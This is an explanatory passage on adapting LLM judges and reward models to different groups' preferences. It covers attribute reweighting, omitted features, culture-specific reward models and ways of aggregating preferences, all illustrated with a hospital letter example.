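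This can add a feature that the command never mentioned, so it can help with proposing features as well as weighting them. But the robot asks only when GPT-4's suggestions are about equally likely, and GPT-4 can be confident and wrong. Suppose a reader in group 2 chooses a letter because it involves her family, and it also happens to be shorter. If the model gives "prefers short letters" a probability of 90%, the system won't ask her, and future letters will be short. Entropy measures doubt among the explanations on the model's list, so it can't show that the right one is missing. A hospital could reduce this risk by occasionally asking people even when the model is confident.

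### Refitting the weights

Once the features are listed, people's choices can correct how much each one counts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this step with 21 language models acting as judges of paired responses. It separates scoring, which it calls perception (which response is clearer, more detailed or more cautious), from weighting, which it calls prioritisation (how much each of these matters to the verdict).

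The study used 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each language model acting as a judge chose the better response in each pair, then identified which had more of each of 87 attributes. It answered every attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because some models favour whichever response comes first. The attribute questions alone took 182.7 million calls to the models.

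Judges agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons even when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude two of the 21 judges, which had a severe bias towards one position. Including them lowers agreement between judges with different winners to 83.6%. In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about exercising at home. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent reply found the other more insightful, so they seem to have disagreed about whether insight or detail matters more.

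The average overstates how much the judges agree when scoring the features that matter most. When they chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Guessing would give 50%. The calculation also leaves out comparisons unless each judge gave the same reply in both orders, which removes many of the close calls. The judges therefore disagree over winners partly because they score the features differently.

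To isolate weighting, Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had at least 20 clear attribute comparisons in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted a regression to each judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma(b + w \cdot d)$$

Here $d$ lists the judge's 87 attribute comparisons, $w$ contains their weights, $b$ allows for a general preference for one position, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. When the researchers fitted the weights separately to two halves of the data, each judge's two sets of weights were very similar (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99). The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. It was 0.575 when every judge's regression used the same attribute comparisons, so differences in scoring can't explain why the weights differ.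 For example, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

A small human study found the same pattern. On 21 cases chosen because models disagreed about them, seven people agreed with each other 57.6% of the time about which response was better and 92.8% of the time about the attributes. The researchers selected the cases and the two or three attributes for each, so these percentages don't measure human disagreement in general.

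The remedy is to keep a judge's attribute comparisons but fit new weights to other people's choices. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to the labels in three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset that had obvious differences in style, the average gain was 3.99 points instead of 5.49.

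They also compared reweighting with LoRA fine-tuning. The table shows how closely four judges agree with the labels. "32" and "256" are the numbers of labels from each dataset.

| Judge | Original | Reweighted, 32 | Reweighted, 256 | Fine-tuned, 256 | Reweighted, all | Fine-tuned, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
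| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Reweighting is the better choice when labels are scarce, because it has only 87 weights to learn. With 32 labels it made two judges slightly worse, but with 256 it helped all four. In a separate test on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges. One likely reason is that a single set of weights can't represent someone who values detail in a medical answer and brevity in a casual one.

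Writing priorities into the prompt gives less control than reweighting attributes. Giving four judges a rubric with the six most heavily weighted attributes raised each judge's agreement with the labels, but for three of them, reweighting the same six attributes raised it more. The rubric also moved Qwen3.5-4B's fitted weights further from the target even as its verdicts improved, so a judge can agree with a group more often without weighting the attributes as the group does.

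The 71.97% is an average over datasets with very different standards. People supplied the labels for nine of the datasets, AI systems for two and benchmark designers for six. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. Reweighting can move a judge towards a given standard, but a developer still has to choose which one. For the letter, a few hundred choices by readers in group 2 might be enough to estimate the weights they give to features, provided the list includes the features they care about.

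### Why new weights can't restore a missing feature

Suppose two letters are identical except that one involves the family, and none of the listed attributes measures this. The judge would find no difference between them on any attribute, so every entry in $d$ would be zero and the formula would give $\sigma(b)$ whatever the weights are. No number of labels from group 2 could give the letter that involves the family a higher reward than the other.

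When the letters' attributes are correlated, reweighting may seem to work because the listed attributes partly capture the effect of the missing one. For example, the list might include warmth but not family involvement, and letters that involve the family are usually warmer. If group 2's true weight is 0.3 on warmth and 0.8 on family involvement, and family involvement rises by 0.5 for each unit of warmth, the omitted-variable formula gives a fitted weight on warmth of 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. The new weights would predict group 2's choices between existing letters quite well, but a system trained on them would learn to write very warm letters to the patient alone.

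Checking agreement on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because warmth and family involvement still go together in those pairs. The hospital would need letters that show one without the other, and it would have to think of f2 before it could write them. So it should collect group 2's features before fitting group 2's weights.

### Reward models for particular cultures

Developers can also train a whole reward model on one culture's preferences instead of adjusting 87 weights. Such a model could in principle learn to value family involvement even if nobody lists it as a feature, but it may instead learn a pattern in the preference data that is easier to learn.

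Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark called CARB that covers ten cultures. For each of 8,576 prompts, a reward model has to pick the culturally appropriate response from four. The best model chose correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Questions about values were the hardest category.

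The researchers then edited responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture to see which changes affected the scores. One edit kept the culture's name but described the wrong custom. The other edits kept the content but removed the culture's name, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. A sound reward model should react strongly to the change in content and weakly to the others. Only three of the ten models did this. The other seven reacted more to surface features than to the cultural content.

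A reward model like those seven might give a high score to a letter that begins "In keeping with your family's traditions" but never mentions the patient's daughter. The test used only 100 responses from each of three cultures. The three models that passed were also among the best on the benchmark, so newer models may well have less of this problem.

The researchers trained a reward model to write out culturally specific criteria before judging. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on CARB from 62.6% to 78.8% and made it less sensitive to surface features. Another method, retrained on the same data, reached 75.5%, so most of the gain probably came from the data rather than from writing criteria. The benchmark's correct answers come from language models that had reference material about each culture. A high score therefore means a reward model recognises the documented view of a culture, which its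 members may not all share.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used people's own ratings. They started from a general reward model and trained a separate version for each of seven countries in the PRISM dataset, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. Their method keeps mainly the pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, then reduces the influence of the strongest disagreements. If $r$ is the general model's reward, $y_+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_-$ is the other one, the pair's weight in training is

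$$W = \min\left(e^{(r(y_+) - r(y_-))/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the general model scores the other response higher by 0.5, and 0.05 if the difference is 3.

The tuned version of the method predicted 63.4% of a country's preferences on average, compared with 58.6% for the general model and 62.1% for ordinary training on the country's data. The largest gain over ordinary training, about 7 points for Mexico, came from an untuned version. With a newer starting model, the general model, ordinary training and the best version of the method differed by less than a point.

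The researchers reduce the influence of strong disagreements because they may be errors or extreme views. This is reasonable when a rater has clicked the wrong button. But if the general model strongly favours letters to the patient alone and group 2 consistently chooses letters that involve the family, group 2's most important preference gets the least weight. On the pairs where raters had disagreed with the general model, the tuned version matched the raters' choices only 28.7% of the time. A version trained on those disagreements without the reduced weights matched them 63.0% of the time, but it predicted only 46.9% of the country's preferences overall. The hospital could distinguish errors from shared preferences by asking several readers about the same pair, since shared preferences are likely to repeat, unlike errors.

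Small groups make this difficult. Oh and colleagues included countries with as few as about 21 respondents, and all the data were in English. If 20 readers each make one choice and 59% pick the letter that involves the family, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference. With 250 readers, it falls to about 3 points. The researchers also warn that a country isn't uniform, but splitting it into smaller groups leaves even fewer labels for each.

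### Averaging, separate rewards and asking

Even with the right features and good estimates of each group's weights, the hospital still has to decide which letter to send. Its choices are letters A and B from the earlier example and a compromise, letter C. Group 1's weights are still 1 for the options and 0.2 for the family, and group 2's are still 0.6 and 0.8.

| Letter | Options | Family | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Average |
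|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.965 |

If the groups are the same size, averaging their rewards selects letter C. It is nobody's favourite, but each group likes it nearly as much as its first choice. Averaging works well here because one letter does both things reasonably well.

Averaging works less well when there is no compromise letter. If the hospital has only A and B and 90% of readers belong to group 1, A has the higher average, 0.92 to 0.81, and group 2 gets the letter it likes least. Averaging can also produce a letter that neither group accepts. Suppose group 1 wants a family involvement of 0.1, group 2 wants 0.9, and readers accept a letter only if it is within 0.3 of what they want. A letter written to the two groups' average of 0.5 is 0.4 away from both. It might mention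 relatives enough to worry a patient who wants privacy, but too little to tell a daughter how to help.

Averages also depend on how consistently people choose. If group 2's readers made the same choices more consistently, so that both their fitted weights doubled, the average would rank B narrowly above C, even though nobody's priorities had changed. One alternative is to choose the letter that is best for the worst-served group, as some training methods described by Oh and colleagues try to do. That would select C, whose lowest reward is 0.93. This method protects small groups from being outvoted, but it also compares rewards between groups, so it has the same problem with scale.

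Separate rewards would send A to group 1 and B to group 2, for an average of 1.01. But the hospital has to know which group each patient belongs to. A patient sent the wrong letter gets a reward of 0.78 or 0.70, an average of 0.74. If the hospital is right with probability $p$, separate rewards beat sending everyone letter C only if

$$1.01p + 0.74(1-p) > 0.965$$

which means that $p$ has to be above 83%. Guessing from nationality or a surname is unlikely to be that accurate when people from the same country disagree.

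The hospital could avoid guessing by asking patients on its admission form, "Would you like your letters to include information for your family?" Patients who answer get the letter they prefer, and those who don't can get letter C. If half the patients answer, the average is about 0.99, which is better than sending C to everyone. The question also serves a patient in group 2 who wants to keep an illness private, which no reward for the whole group could do.

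Asking patients has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Forms are already long, a patient may answer while a relative watches, and preferences can change after a serious diagnosis. The hospital can't realistically ask a separate question about each of 87 attributes, so it should save its questions for features on which patients differ a lot and a wrong guess does serious harm. It can use patients' average preferences for the rest.

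The question about the family also exists only because someone at the hospital thought to ask it. An open question, such as "Is there anything else you would like your letters to do?", lets patients name something nobody has listed. Staff would have to read the replies themselves, or at least check a sample, because a language model sorting them could misfile "please write to my daughter too" under tone.
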